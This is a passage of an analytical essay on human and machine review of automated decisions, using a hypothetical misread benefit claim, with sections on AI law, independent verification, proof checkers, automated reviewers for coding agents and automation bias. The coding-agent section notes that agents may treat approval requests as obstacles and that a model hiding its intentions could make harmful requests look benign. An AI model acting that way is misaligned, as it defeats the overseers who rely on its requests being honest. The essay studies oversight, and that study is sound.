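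Article 22B matters in the benefit case because a claimant's walking distance is health data. If the caseworker's click does not count as review, offering the woman an appeal would not be enough to make the refusal lawful. The agency would also need either her explicit consent, or a contract or law that permits the automated decision together with a substantial public interest that data protection law recognises.

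The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has published draft criteria for meaningful involvement. In the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), updated on 31 March, the regulator states that the person should:

- assess the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome
- have the ability, discretion and authority to change it
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks
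- consider the relevant data and factors behind the decision

The list is not exhaustive, and the organisation should keep a record of what the person did. The guidance is still labelled a draft, so the wording may change.

The person must also get involved before the organisation applies the decision, while it is still possible to change the recommendation. An appeal after the refusal is therefore a safeguard for an automated decision and does not turn it into a human one. Helping to design the system does not count either, because designers finish their work long before any particular claim arrives. The caseworker could also satisfy the criteria as a switch rather than a gate, in Baum and Laux's terms, provided she read every file before the refusals went out.

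The ICO also rejects occasional spot checks as meaningful involvement. If the agency examined one refusal in 20, the other 19 would still be solely automated decisions. This follows from the idea that the protection belongs to each individual. A careful review of somebody else's claim doesn't help the woman unless it leads the agency to correct an error that also affected hers. For the same reason, the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* says employers must provide such involvement for every job candidate, including those with low scores.

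One of the ICO's examples suggests that its standard is lower than it first appears. An automated clocking-in system reports that an employee has been late several times, and a human resources manager reviews the data and issues a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement, though the example does not mention anyone asking the employee why they were late or checking that the clock worked. The manager could meet the criteria without learning of circumstances that individual justice is supposed to take into account, such as a sick child or a cancelled train. The Amsterdam court, by contrast, gave considerable weight to whether anyone had spoken to the driver.

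The last criterion is also ambiguous for the caseworker who studies Model A's report carefully but never opens the file. She took into account the distance of 400 metres on which Model A based its recommendation. That is enough if "relevant data" means the facts in the report. If it includes the letter from which Model A took the figure, she also needed to read that letter, which could expose the error.

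### California's definition

California's privacy regulations, which took effect in January 2026, are more explicit. They cover businesses that use technology to replace or substantially replace human decision-making, which means using its output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, have the authority to make or change the decision, and review and analyse the output together with "any other information that is relevant" to making or changing it. Businesses already using such technology for significant decisions have until January 2027 to comply with the rules on it.

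The regulations do not govern public agencies, but suppose a private disability insurer in California ran the same process. An employee who read only Model A's report would have analysed the output but ignored the letter, which is clearly relevant to changing the decision. Under the wording of the definition, the insurer would have made its refusal without human involvement. California's regulations require less understanding of how the system works than the ICO does, but they more clearly require the employee to look beyond the system's output. Looking beyond the output matters more for catching Model A's mistake, because an employee could understand the model's general limits very well and still have no reason to doubt this particular figure.

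### Parliament's human rights committee

In September 2026, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a dedicated AI Bill, a new regulator and bans on the most dangerous uses of AI. In its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the committee wrote of automated decisions that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough". Crick (2026) explains in *Human rights in the loop* that the committee thinks the reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, not one simply shaped by the system's output.

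This goes further than the ICO's draft. A caseworker could have full authority, good training and an open file, and still read the consultant's letter looking for the 400 metres that Model A had led her to expect, in which case she would find it. The committee's standard addresses that risk, though it does not necessarily require the agency to hide Model A's conclusion until she has formed her own.

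Crick is a scientific adviser to a UK government department, though he was writing in a personal capacity. He adds that reviewers need real permission and practical power to act on their judgement in the time available. A caseworker who has 90 seconds for each claim, or whose manager complains whenever she disagrees with the model, can make little use of her formal authority.

The committee's recommendations are not law. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* says that the government had made no commitments by the deadline for its response.

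### What the official knows about the machine

The safeguards in Article 22C no longer apply once a person is meaningfully involved, however strongly the machine influenced the result. In *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, Samiul Huq (2026) argues that the *Tameside* duty, an older rule of English public law, fills part of this gap. It requires officials to take reasonable steps to inform themselves before they decide.

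The duty is named after Tameside, where a newly elected council in 1976 wanted to keep its grammar schools, which select pupils by ability. This left the council little time to choose the pupils. The education secretary thought this unreasonable, partly because teachers had threatened not to cooperate, and ordered the council to carry out an earlier plan for non-selective schools. Lord Diplock asked whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information to answer it. He concluded that the minister had not informed himself adequately, because he knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without them.

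Samiul Huq argues that when AI materially influences a decision, reasonable inquiry covers whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as the facts of the case. How much the official must find out depends on the statute and on how heavily the official relies on the system. If tests had shown that Model A often confuses a patient's past and present abilities when a letter mentions both, an agency that knew this would find it hard to defend relying on Model A's figure without opening the letter. On Huq's argument, an agency that had never run such tests could also be at fault for relying on the model without checking its reliability. *AI in local decision making*, by the law firm Browne Jacobson, adds that an authority that cannot explain the origin, relevance or quality of key input data may struggle to justify its decision.

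But courts apply the duty leniently. In a 2014 case about the reburial of Richard III, the High Court held that the authority decides how far to inquire. A judge will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information, not merely because further inquiry would have been sensible. Samiul Huq reports that Paul Craig, who wrote a standard textbook on administrative law, doubts that this test is demanding enough for AI and suggests closer scrutiny where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq thinks the existing test is adequate, because the more an authority relies on a system, the more a rational decision depends on information about the system's reliability.

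In the benefit case, the woman could argue that no reasonable agency would decide how far she can walk without reading a letter it already had. The agency could reply that it did read the letter, using a system it had tested and found more reliable than its staff. If a court accepted that reply, the agency could satisfy its duty to inquire with evidence about Model A, even though no person had examined her claim.

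## The view that a separate machine can do the review

On the third view, nobody at the agency needs to open the woman's file as long as a second system reads the consultant's letter correctly and can stop the refusal. Supporters agree with the previous view that approval is not enough and that the merits need a fresh examination, but they deny that only a person can do it.

Their argument starts with workload. A caseworker with 200 claims to finish by Friday will probably read the first few files more carefully than the last, and may stop opening them altogether. A machine can read the two-hundredth file as thoroughly as the first, including the attachments, and save a record of what it read and concluded. Every claimant would then get the check that the woman would have got only if a conscientious caseworker had handled her file on a quiet day.

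If Model B checks Model A and no person takes part, the refusal is still a solely automated decision under UK and EU law. Supporters can reply that the legal test is whether a person took part, while the woman mainly needs something to detect the figure of 40.

### What has to be separate

A second machine can easily produce just a second report. To get a real check, the agency has to separate several things, beginning with the evidence. B needs the letter itself, because A's report leaves out the figure of 40. OpenAI trained a model to review code and found that it caught more of the real faults, and that more of its warnings were correct, when it could search the whole project and run the code.

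B should also answer before it sees A's conclusion, which is easier to guarantee with a machine than with a person. The agency can run B in a fresh session without access to A's report, save B's answer, and only then ask B to explain any difference from A's. The cybersecurity researcher Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, recommends the same order for human reviewers, since someone who reads the machine's verdict first may adopt its assumptions.

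A fresh session of A starts without the earlier conclusion but has the same tendency that produced it. If A tends to treat the first number in a sentence as the current one, a second copy will probably do the same. A model from another developer might not, although similar training data could have given it the same tendency.

Even a very different model can repeat the error if it gets the same instructions and tools. Suppose the agency tells A to "extract the walking distance from the medical evidence". That instruction assumes there is one distance, but the letter contains two. B would do better with a question written by someone who had not seen A's instructions, such as how far the claimant can walk now and when the doctor measured it. If the software that turns scanned letters into text drops the words "before her operation", B will also work from the incomplete text unless it gets the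 original scan.

B also needs a sound standard to check against. If the agency's staff guidance leaves out the words "without stopping", both models could correctly apply the guidance and refuse someone who can cover 60 metres only by resting twice. Checking against the legislation would expose that mistake, but it would not settle the case of the claimant whose pain flares up, because the legislation is unclear on that point.

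Finally, B must be able to block the refusal. A warning on a screen that nobody reads would leave the woman without her benefit. The agency also has to decide whether B can then grant the claim, substituting a different decision as merits review requires, or can only hold the case for somebody else to decide.

### IEEE 1012 and the shared model

Engineers faced a version of this problem long before language models. Organisations that depend on software often pay a separate team to check it, a practice called independent verification and validation. The main standard for such work is IEEE 1012, and IEEE (2025), an engineers' professional body, published the current edition. The standard recognises three kinds of independence:

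- Technical independence means that the checkers did not develop the system and form their own understanding of the problem.
- Managerial independence means that a separate organisation runs the check and chooses what to examine and how.
- Financial independence means that the developers do not control the checkers' budget.

The last two protect checkers from pressure. According to a National Academies Press text, deadlines and tight budgets can push managers to cut independent checking when they should expand it. If the team responsible for Model A could cancel Model B's contract, B's operator would have a reason to keep the number of blocked refusals low.

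Ghanem objects that two organisations can meet all three conditions and still share blind spots. Suppose the agency hires a rival company to run B. The company has its own staff, answers to the agency's auditors and has a protected budget, but it licenses the same language model as the company behind A, so both systems could misread the letter in the same way. A strict reader of the standard might reply that sharing a model violates technical independence. That reply is harder to defend if the companies use different products built on the same base model or trained on the same public text.

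His underlying point is that the standard uses organisational separation as a proxy for a statistical property. Let *b* be the probability that A makes an error on a particular file, and *t* the probability that B misses that error. Averaged over all files, the probability that an error gets past both systems is

P(escape) = E[*b*] × E[*t*] + Cov(*b*, *t*)

The first term is the product of the two average failure rates. The second term, the covariance, is positive when the files that are hard for A are also hard for B.

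The covariance can matter far more than either failure rate. For example, an agency might have 10,000 files, of which 1,000 contain a letter that mentions both past and present abilities. A misreads half of those letters, and B misses half of A's misreadings. Neither makes any mistakes on the other 9,000 files. Each system has an average failure rate of 5 per cent, so if the agency assumed independence, it would expect 25 errors to get through, but 250 would, because all the failures fall on the same kind of letter.

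Ghanem proposes to detect this with seeded errors, which are known mistakes that testers place in the review queue without reference to A. The agency would compare how often B misses A's own errors with how often it misses the seeded ones. In the example, B misses 50 per cent of A's errors and would miss 5 per cent of the seeded errors if the testers spread them evenly across the files. The ratio is 10, whereas independent systems would have a ratio of 1. The agency would have to repeat the test whenever either company updated its model.

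He also divides what two systems can share into six dimensions and suggests how to test each one.

| Dimension | What the two systems may share | Suggested test |
|---|---|---|
| Data provenance | Training text, including any errors or planted material in it | Disclose the overlap; plant traceable examples in public sources |
| Model lineage | A base model, a common "teacher" model or an architecture | Compare their mistakes on cases with known answers |
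| Training procedure and vendor | Feedback data, safety training and evaluation tests | Compare vendors; hide which model wrote each output |
| Toolchain and context | Instructions, reference sources and surrounding software | Audit the set-up; plant test instructions |
| Verification method | Reliance on learned judgement instead of fixed rules or proof | Work out which kinds of error each fixed check covers |
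| Basis of the check | The same expectation or written specification | Have whoever owns the requirement review the specification |

Switching to another vendor changes the third dimension and part of the second. It usually leaves much of the first unchanged, because vendors train on overlapping public text. So the agency cannot assume that B will catch A's errors just because A and B come from different companies, although researchers have found that combining different models helps somewhat. Ghanem's article reports no new experiment, and he presents his claim about systems that build, defend and test software as a hypothesis.

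He argues that people also make correlated mistakes, and that whether a given person is independent of a given machine has to be measured, so he does not conclude that a person must check every case. He reserves for people the power to decide what the system ought to do and to halt it, and responsibility for the result. None of these requires a caseworker to approve individual refusals.

### Proofs and proof checkers

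Mathematics offers the clearest example of a check that uses a different method from the report. A written proof is a report because its author states a conclusion and gives reasons for it. Traditionally, another mathematician checks the proof by reading it, and may accept the same plausible but faulty step. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck" that Lean, a proof assistant introduced in 2013, helps relieve. Someone rewrites the proof as computer code, and Lean tests whether the conclusion follows.

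A small program called the kernel does the essential checking. It applies fixed logical rules and is not trained on text, so it lacks a language model's tendency to accept arguments because they sound right. Its method makes the check independent, even if one model wrote both the proof and the code.

The kernel is still software and can contain bugs. Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, which led to a short spike of discoveries in Lean and other checkers. Lean's developers recommend running important proofs through several separately written checkers, hoping that a bug in one will be absent from the others. Breitner also wrote a formally verified checker, which mathematicians used in November 2026 to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers.

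A release by OpenAI shows what happens when only some reports get this kind of check. On 6 October 2026 the company posted 722 AI-written manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, and the next day it withdrew three of them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. Retraction Watch also reported that OpenAI revised 14 more manuscripts, with changes ranging from repaired proofs to a corrected citation.

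About 45 per cent of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn ones did, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean. If a sign error breaks an argument, some step does not follow, and Lean's kernel would reject it. But the withdrawals are weak statistical evidence for the value of the code, because they came from a single error and more than half of the manuscripts had no code. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the company will add more code as it obtains it.

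Lean also cannot determine whether the statement it has checked is the one the author meant. Xena illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. A two-line version in Lean looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a properly written statement, although it would not accept a proof of it.

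The opposite problem, a valid proof of something other than the headline result, is more dangerous for a careless reader. In about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper's headline result is Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never said that the code covered every main theorem, but someone who saw "checked in Lean" could easily assume that it did.

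A mathematician who knows Lean can often compare the two statements easily, but not always. The company Axiom used AI to produce a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and in November Xena's author had yet to meet anyone who claimed to have checked all of them carefully. With such a proof, a human reviewer has to read the definitions instead of following the argument, which is less work but still a lot.

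This kind of check suits one part of the benefit claim, the 50-metre rule. The agency could write the rule as code, and a simple program would apply it without error. Given a distance of 400 metres, the program would correctly refuse the claim. But A made its mistake earlier, when it turned the consultant's sentence into a current walking distance. That step resembles writing the formal statement of a theorem, and no fixed set of rules can confirm that A has interpreted the letter correctly. Ghanem makes the same point about software, that the weakness of deterministic (fixed-rule) checks is how little they cover.

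### Automated reviewers in coding agents

Software companies already use learned models as reviewers on a large scale. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, an AI system that writes software and runs commands on a user's computer. It asked users for permission before it ran commands or changed files, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that they accepted 93 per cent of the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97 per cent. The same users rejected 39 per cent of Claude's longer plans, so they were willing to reject a request when it gave them something substantial to consider.

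Many users avoided the requests altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) found that a sizable minority of people using the Codex agent inside OpenAI had approved in advance every command beginning with "python", which lets an agent do almost anything.

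Both companies responded by letting a second model answer the requests. *Auto-review* calls OpenAI's version "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant" because the agent's permissions stay the same. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can work freely. The reviewer examined the other 720 and denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of those denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

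The automated reviewer approved about 99 per cent of requests, a higher share than Claude Code's users did. Most requests are harmless, so an approval rate is weak evidence of whether anyone is paying attention. To find out, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 13.6 per cent of these commands, while the automated reviewer blocked 89 per cent. The testers blocked only six that the reviewer allowed.

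People also blocked fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17 per cent early in the session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, while the machine's rate stayed flat. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than an ordinary user. Anthropic was also testing its own product. Even so, the decline within a session is what supporters of machine review would predict for a caseworker with a long queue.

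These reviewers are only partly separate from the agents they review. Each has its own instructions and can block actions. Trębacz and colleagues explain that the main agent is trained to finish the task, which pushes it to treat an approval request as one more obstacle, so a separate reviewer has the narrower job of deciding whether the action should run. But OpenAI's reviewer is a Codex agent, and Anthropic built its reviewer on another Claude model. On Ghanem's dimensions, each reviewer has the same vendor as the agent it reviews and probably shares much else with it.

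The two companies give their reviewers different evidence. Anthropic's reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's own explanations or the results of earlier commands. This stops the agent from talking the reviewer into a bad decision, and the reviewer performed worse in tests when it received the extra material. Without that material, however, the reviewer sometimes cannot tell whether the agent looked up a detail or invented it. OpenAI's reviewer can read the agent's visible messages and the results, but not its hidden reasoning. For the benefit claim, the equivalent of Anthropic's choice would be to withhold A's report from B. Withholding the consultant's letter as well would make the check useless, because A's error was in misreading that letter.

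Anthropic's reviewer made a mistake rather like Model A's. In a set of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised, it let 17 per cent through. It usually identified the action as dangerous but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. A user might have asked the agent to "clean up" some proposed changes, and the reviewer treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Model A similarly misinterpreted the figure of 400 metres, which did appear in the letter.

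Both companies acknowledge that their reviewers have limits. OpenAI's examines only actions that cross the sandbox boundary, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look benign. Anthropic says that switching to automated review is "arguably a regression" for someone who already checks every action carefully, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The experiment compared the machine with people working through a stream of requests, so it supports replacing the caseworker who clicked "approve" on the refusal, but it does not show that a machine would do better than the colleague who opened the file and read the letter.

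## The view that checking case by case is the wrong safeguard

The caseworker, her colleague and Model B all became involved after the agency had chosen to let Model A read medical letters. On the fourth view, that choice is what needed a review. Before the agency switched Model A on, someone could have tested it on letters that mention both past and present abilities. They would probably have found the fault, and the woman's benefit would not have depended on which caseworker got her file.

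Supporters of this view agree that ceremonial approval is worthless, but they disagree with the second view because they doubt that even a conscientious official with full authority will reliably catch a machine's mistakes.

### Ben Green's argument

Green (2022) states this view most fully in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. He collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents, court rulings and manuals that give people some oversight of government algorithms. By oversight he means a person's judgement when the system produces its output on a particular case. Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven ask for human involvement that is "meaningful".

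Green argues that none of these approaches works. An agency can avoid the first, at least under the letter of the law, by having somebody click "approve". The second gives officials freedom they mostly use badly, according to experiments in which people followed wrong recommendations and overrode right ones. The third usually sets requirements much like the ICO's. But many officials can already disagree with the system, explanations of how it works sometimes make people trust a wrong answer more, and people told to verify a machine's output still rely on it. He cites one contrary study, in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their screening tool's errors.

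Green adds that if oversight fails, requiring it can do harm by making a flawed system look safe to adopt. His main example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court worried about the program's errors and biases but relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular, because the tool is useful only if it changes some sentences, and then it has to be good enough to do so.

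Green also argues that these policies shift blame from those who deploy a system to those who use it. Detroit police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly identified him. The companies behind the system blamed the officers, and the police chief called it sloppy investigative work, though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to put the system into use.

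### Responsibility without control

Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, calls a process "quasi-automated" if the person in it merely rubber-stamps the results. One of his cases is border searches of airline passengers. Software combines booking records with social media data to estimate which passengers are likely to be criminals, and police officers search the people it picks out. Officers may in theory ignore a recommendation, but Wagner thinks this very unlikely, partly because the police use the result of every search, including the fruitless ones, to calibrate the software. He also cites a figure from Frontex, the EU's border agency, that border guards have on average 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate. Officers are nevertheless personally liable for mistakes, while Wagner knew of no framework for holding the software's developers liable.

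Wagner's evidence that officers comply comes largely from conversations with people who know the work, so the case explains the idea better than it shows how common the practice is. His remedy is milder than Green's. He would apply the rules on fully automated decisions to quasi-automated ones, and he hopes this would push employers to give staff more time, training and authority. He sees a person who rarely disagrees with the machine as a warning sign. Green replies to arguments of this kind that an agency should improve or stop using a system that officials often have to override.

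*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) is about who gets blamed when something goes wrong. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

Her most detailed case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot could not work and the pilots had to fly without the computer's usual protections. One of them pulled the nose up, and the aircraft stalled. A pilot can recover from a stall only by pushing the nose down. Neither pilot could tell from the controls what the other was doing. When the nose was at its highest, the computer rejected the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped, so the warning sounded again whenever a pilot began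 to lower the nose. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze.

American news coverage focused on the pilots, although the French investigators also criticised the pilots' training and the feedback the aircraft gave them. Airbus already knew that this type of sensor could ice up and had begun replacing it. Elish does not deny that the pilots made a fatal mistake, but she points out that the two junior pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft, and that the certification rules treated an autopilot as working correctly as long as it gave the pilots enough time to take over. Her argument is about who gets the blame, and she acknowledges that automation has made flying much safer overall.

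If newspapers reported on the woman who was refused a disability benefit, the agency could point to the caseworker's click in the same way, even though other people had designed the caseworker's screen.

### What the person is there to do

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue in *Humans in the Loop* that lawmakers often require a person to be involved in automated decisions without deciding what that person is for. They identify nine possible roles. The person might correct errors, act as a backstop when the system fails, give reasons for decisions, protect the dignity of the people affected, or take the blame. The person might also stand in for human values, slow the process down, keep a job that would otherwise disappear, or help people deal with the system. The caseworker who clicked "approve" could take the blame for the refusal and slowed it a little, but she did nothing to correct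 it.

Michigan's unemployment agency shows how much can depend on correcting errors. Its MIDAS system accused people of benefit fraud, sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that many of them never checked, and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds if they did not reply. A later audit found that 93 per cent of the accusations made without human involvement were wrong, compared with 44 per cent of those a person had reviewed. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so human review may not account for the whole difference.

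After a lawsuit, the state promised to involve a person in every finding of fraud. Crootof and colleagues rightly present MIDAS as a warning against leaving people out. But a process that wrongly accuses 44 people in every 100 is also a good example of what Green objects to, because adding a reviewer made a terrible system somewhat better and allowed the state to keep it.

### How oversight wears people down

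In August 2026, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argued in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the problem gets worse with use: "oversight degrades the overseer". They write about AI agents such as Claude Code, whose users have to follow the agent's plan, tools and results while trying to get their own work done. Repeated requests for approval make people less careful, as happened with Anthropic's testers.

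Skill fades more slowly. People who hand a task to a machine get less practice at it, so they become worse at noticing when the machine does it badly. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation. A caseworker who had spent two years approving Model A's summaries might no longer be good at reading consultants' letters, even if a new manager ordered her to open every file.

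Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers may treat people's approvals as a sign that an agent has done well. If tired users approve whatever is fluent and confident, training will favour agents that write fluent, confident summaries, which are even easier to approve unread. The researchers present this loop as a risk and have not observed it in a deployed system. Much of their evidence on fading skills comes from other kinds of automation or from users' own accounts, so the long-term effect on people who oversee agents is still partly inferred.

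They want to repair human oversight rather than abandon it. Their proposals include making reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's, having them do some cases unaided, moving them between tasks, and planting errors to see whether they notice. They warn that employers could turn such monitoring into surveillance of staff.

### Approval before use

In the first stage of Green's proposal, the agency must justify the algorithm before using it, in a written report on whether it should be used in the decision at all. Green would rule out some uses no matter how accurate the algorithm became, and gives as examples facial recognition and predictive policing, which many critics consider unjust in themselves. For other uses, the answer depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the system is. To be trustworthy, a system must have passed rigorous tests on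 the specific task and be open to outside scrutiny. The standard is higher where mistakes do more harm.

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy system** | People decide, using the system only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| **More trustworthy system** | The system decides, mostly or entirely | People decide, using the system only if research shows a benefit |

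If the agency plans to have people oversee the system, it must also show that they can do it. Researchers would first run experiments with members of the public, which are quick and cheap, and then with the officials who would do the job. The benefit agency would have to show that caseworkers who see Model A's reports catch misread letters. If they did not, the agency could not offer their review as a safeguard. It would also have to keep monitoring how caseworkers used the system after launch.

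In the second stage, the public or an elected body must approve the report before the agency can go ahead. One of Green's models is a 2018 law in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval, after a public meeting, before they use surveillance technology.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU institutions' use of personal data, adopted part of this argument in September 2025. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* cites Green in recommending public evaluation and approval before deployment, and warns that relying on human operators alone can legitimise defective systems. But the EDPS wants this advance approval to complement human oversight, and it still regards the moment before a decision takes effect as the most important time for a person to step in.

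One of its examples shows a weakness in testing oversight by experiment. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups, which received different levels of help. Advisers had the authority to override it, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. An experiment might have shown that advisers could spot bad classifications without revealing that managers would keep them from making corrections, which is why the monitoring after launch matters so much.

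The EDPS also describes a 2023 proposal by Johann Laux, based on a principle he calls institutionalised distrust. Democracies rely on safeguards such as courts and limited terms of office rather than assuming that officials are able and honest. Laux would treat the people who oversee AI in the same way. Organisations would have to justify each system and disclose how well its oversight performs in tests. Overseers would serve limited terms, decide in groups and have narrow powers, and people could challenge the results in court. Laux concedes that AI systems would still carry risk.

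### The unusual case

One objection is that by testing Model A in advance, the agency can learn how often it goes wrong, but not whom it has just failed. Suppose only one file in 1,000 has a letter that mentions both past and present abilities, and Model A misreads half of those letters. If the agency tests it on 2,000 files chosen at random, it should expect to find one such mistake, and has more than a one-in-three chance of finding none. Either result would make Model A look very accurate, but if the agency handles 50,000 claims a year, about 25 people will have their letters misread.

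A good tester would write difficult letters on purpose rather than rely on a random sample, and that could well have exposed this fault. But testers can only write the kinds of difficult letter they think of. Mitchell and colleagues likewise say of agents that nobody can list in advance everything a flexible system might do. Elish observes that most accidents combine circumstances in ways nobody anticipated.

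Some unusual cases involve no malfunction. Crootof and colleagues imagine a system that calculates the risk of a medical treatment on the reasonable assumption that blood transfusions are available. The assumption fails for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions, and a doctor who knows the patient can allow for that. But a person who looks at every case may still overlook the unusual one.

Green accepts much of this. He opposes simply leaving algorithms to run by themselves, and he agrees that individual justice requires human judgement where a decision involves ethics or context. He would therefore probably want a person to decide the claim of the woman whose pain flares up. But his table sorts kinds of decision, not individual claims. Most claims under the 50-metre rule need little discretion, and a person or a machine has to read her file to discover that hers is different.

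Green's objection to human oversight is also narrower than it first appears. He argues that judging whether a machine's prediction is sound is harder than making a prediction oneself. That is a reason to prefer the colleague who opened the file and worked out the answer himself to the caseworker who studies Model A's report. Much of his evidence also concerns forecasts, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, which nothing in the defendant's file can settle. The consultant's letter, by contrast, settles how far the woman can walk.

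### A remedy for one decision

The other half of the reply is that a person wrongly refused needs that refusal corrected, however good the system is on average. Green concedes much less on this point. He criticises laws that let people ask for human review after an automated decision, because they put the burden on people the decision has already harmed. Many of them will not know about the right or have the means to use it, and correction can be slow. He also expects that in most settings the reviewer will not improve the decision.

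The first three points are good reasons not to rely on appeals alone, but not reasons to deny the woman an appeal. The last is a weaker objection to merits review by a tribunal than to asking an official whether the computer was right. Green's two stages would give the public a say in whether the agency may use Model A but include no procedure for reversing an individual refusal, whereas Laux's proposal at least lets people go to court.

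The EDPS recommends clear ways to appeal, partly because complaints can reveal faults that developers and auditors have missed. If the woman wins her appeal, the agency will learn that Model A misreads letters like hers, and it can look for the other 24.

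## Do human reviewers catch the machine's errors?

A legal requirement that a person examine the merits would have helped the woman who was refused a disability benefit only if that person had noticed Model A's mistake. Researchers test whether people notice such mistakes by giving professionals some advice that is wrong and counting how often they reject it. Professionals often accept the wrong advice, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite available evidence against it.

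### The heart-sound trial

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, November 2026) reports a trial in which 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Each recording came with a recommendation that appeared to come from an AI system but had been set by the researchers. They told participants that the system was 96 per cent accurate, but the recommendations were right for 90 per cent of the first ten recordings, 60 per cent of the next ten, 50 per cent of the third ten and none of the last ten.

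Half the participants saw the recommendation before they heard the sound. The other half had to give their own answer first, and could change it after seeing the recommendation. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing, and the researchers expected it to help people reject bad advice.

Average accuracy fell from about 81 per cent on the first ten recordings to 58 per cent on the last ten, where random guessing would have given 50 per cent. Every recommendation in the last ten was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so the participants followed the wrong advice 42 per cent of the time.

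The participants who answered first also did badly. Their initial answers were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning, so they could still classify the sounds. But once the advice deteriorated, they did worse after seeing it than before, so they were abandoning correct answers. On the last ten recordings, their final answers were 52 per cent accurate, compared with 65 per cent for those who had seen the advice first. Each group had only 24 people, whose scores varied widely, so this gap is weak evidence that answering first does harm, but the results do show that answering first does not reliably protect people from bad advice.

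The participants' confidence in their own answers fell sooner than their trust in the system, perhaps because of the 96 per cent figure. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that they doubted themselves before they doubted the machine. After the experiment, only six of the 48 mentioned that the system had become less reliable, and only 18 said they had noticed it when the researchers asked directly about changes. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) likewise report that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions.

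Each sound came with a picture of its waveform. For the last ten recordings, the researchers used pictures from different recordings as a further clue that something was wrong, so they cannot separate the effect of the mismatched pictures from the effect of the bad advice. However, the participants who answered before seeing the advice saw the same mismatched pictures, and their initial accuracy held up.

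### When the reviewer would have been wrong anyway

A reviewer who agrees with a wrong recommendation may have deferred to the machine or made the same mistake independently. To tell which, researchers need to know what the reviewer would have decided alone.

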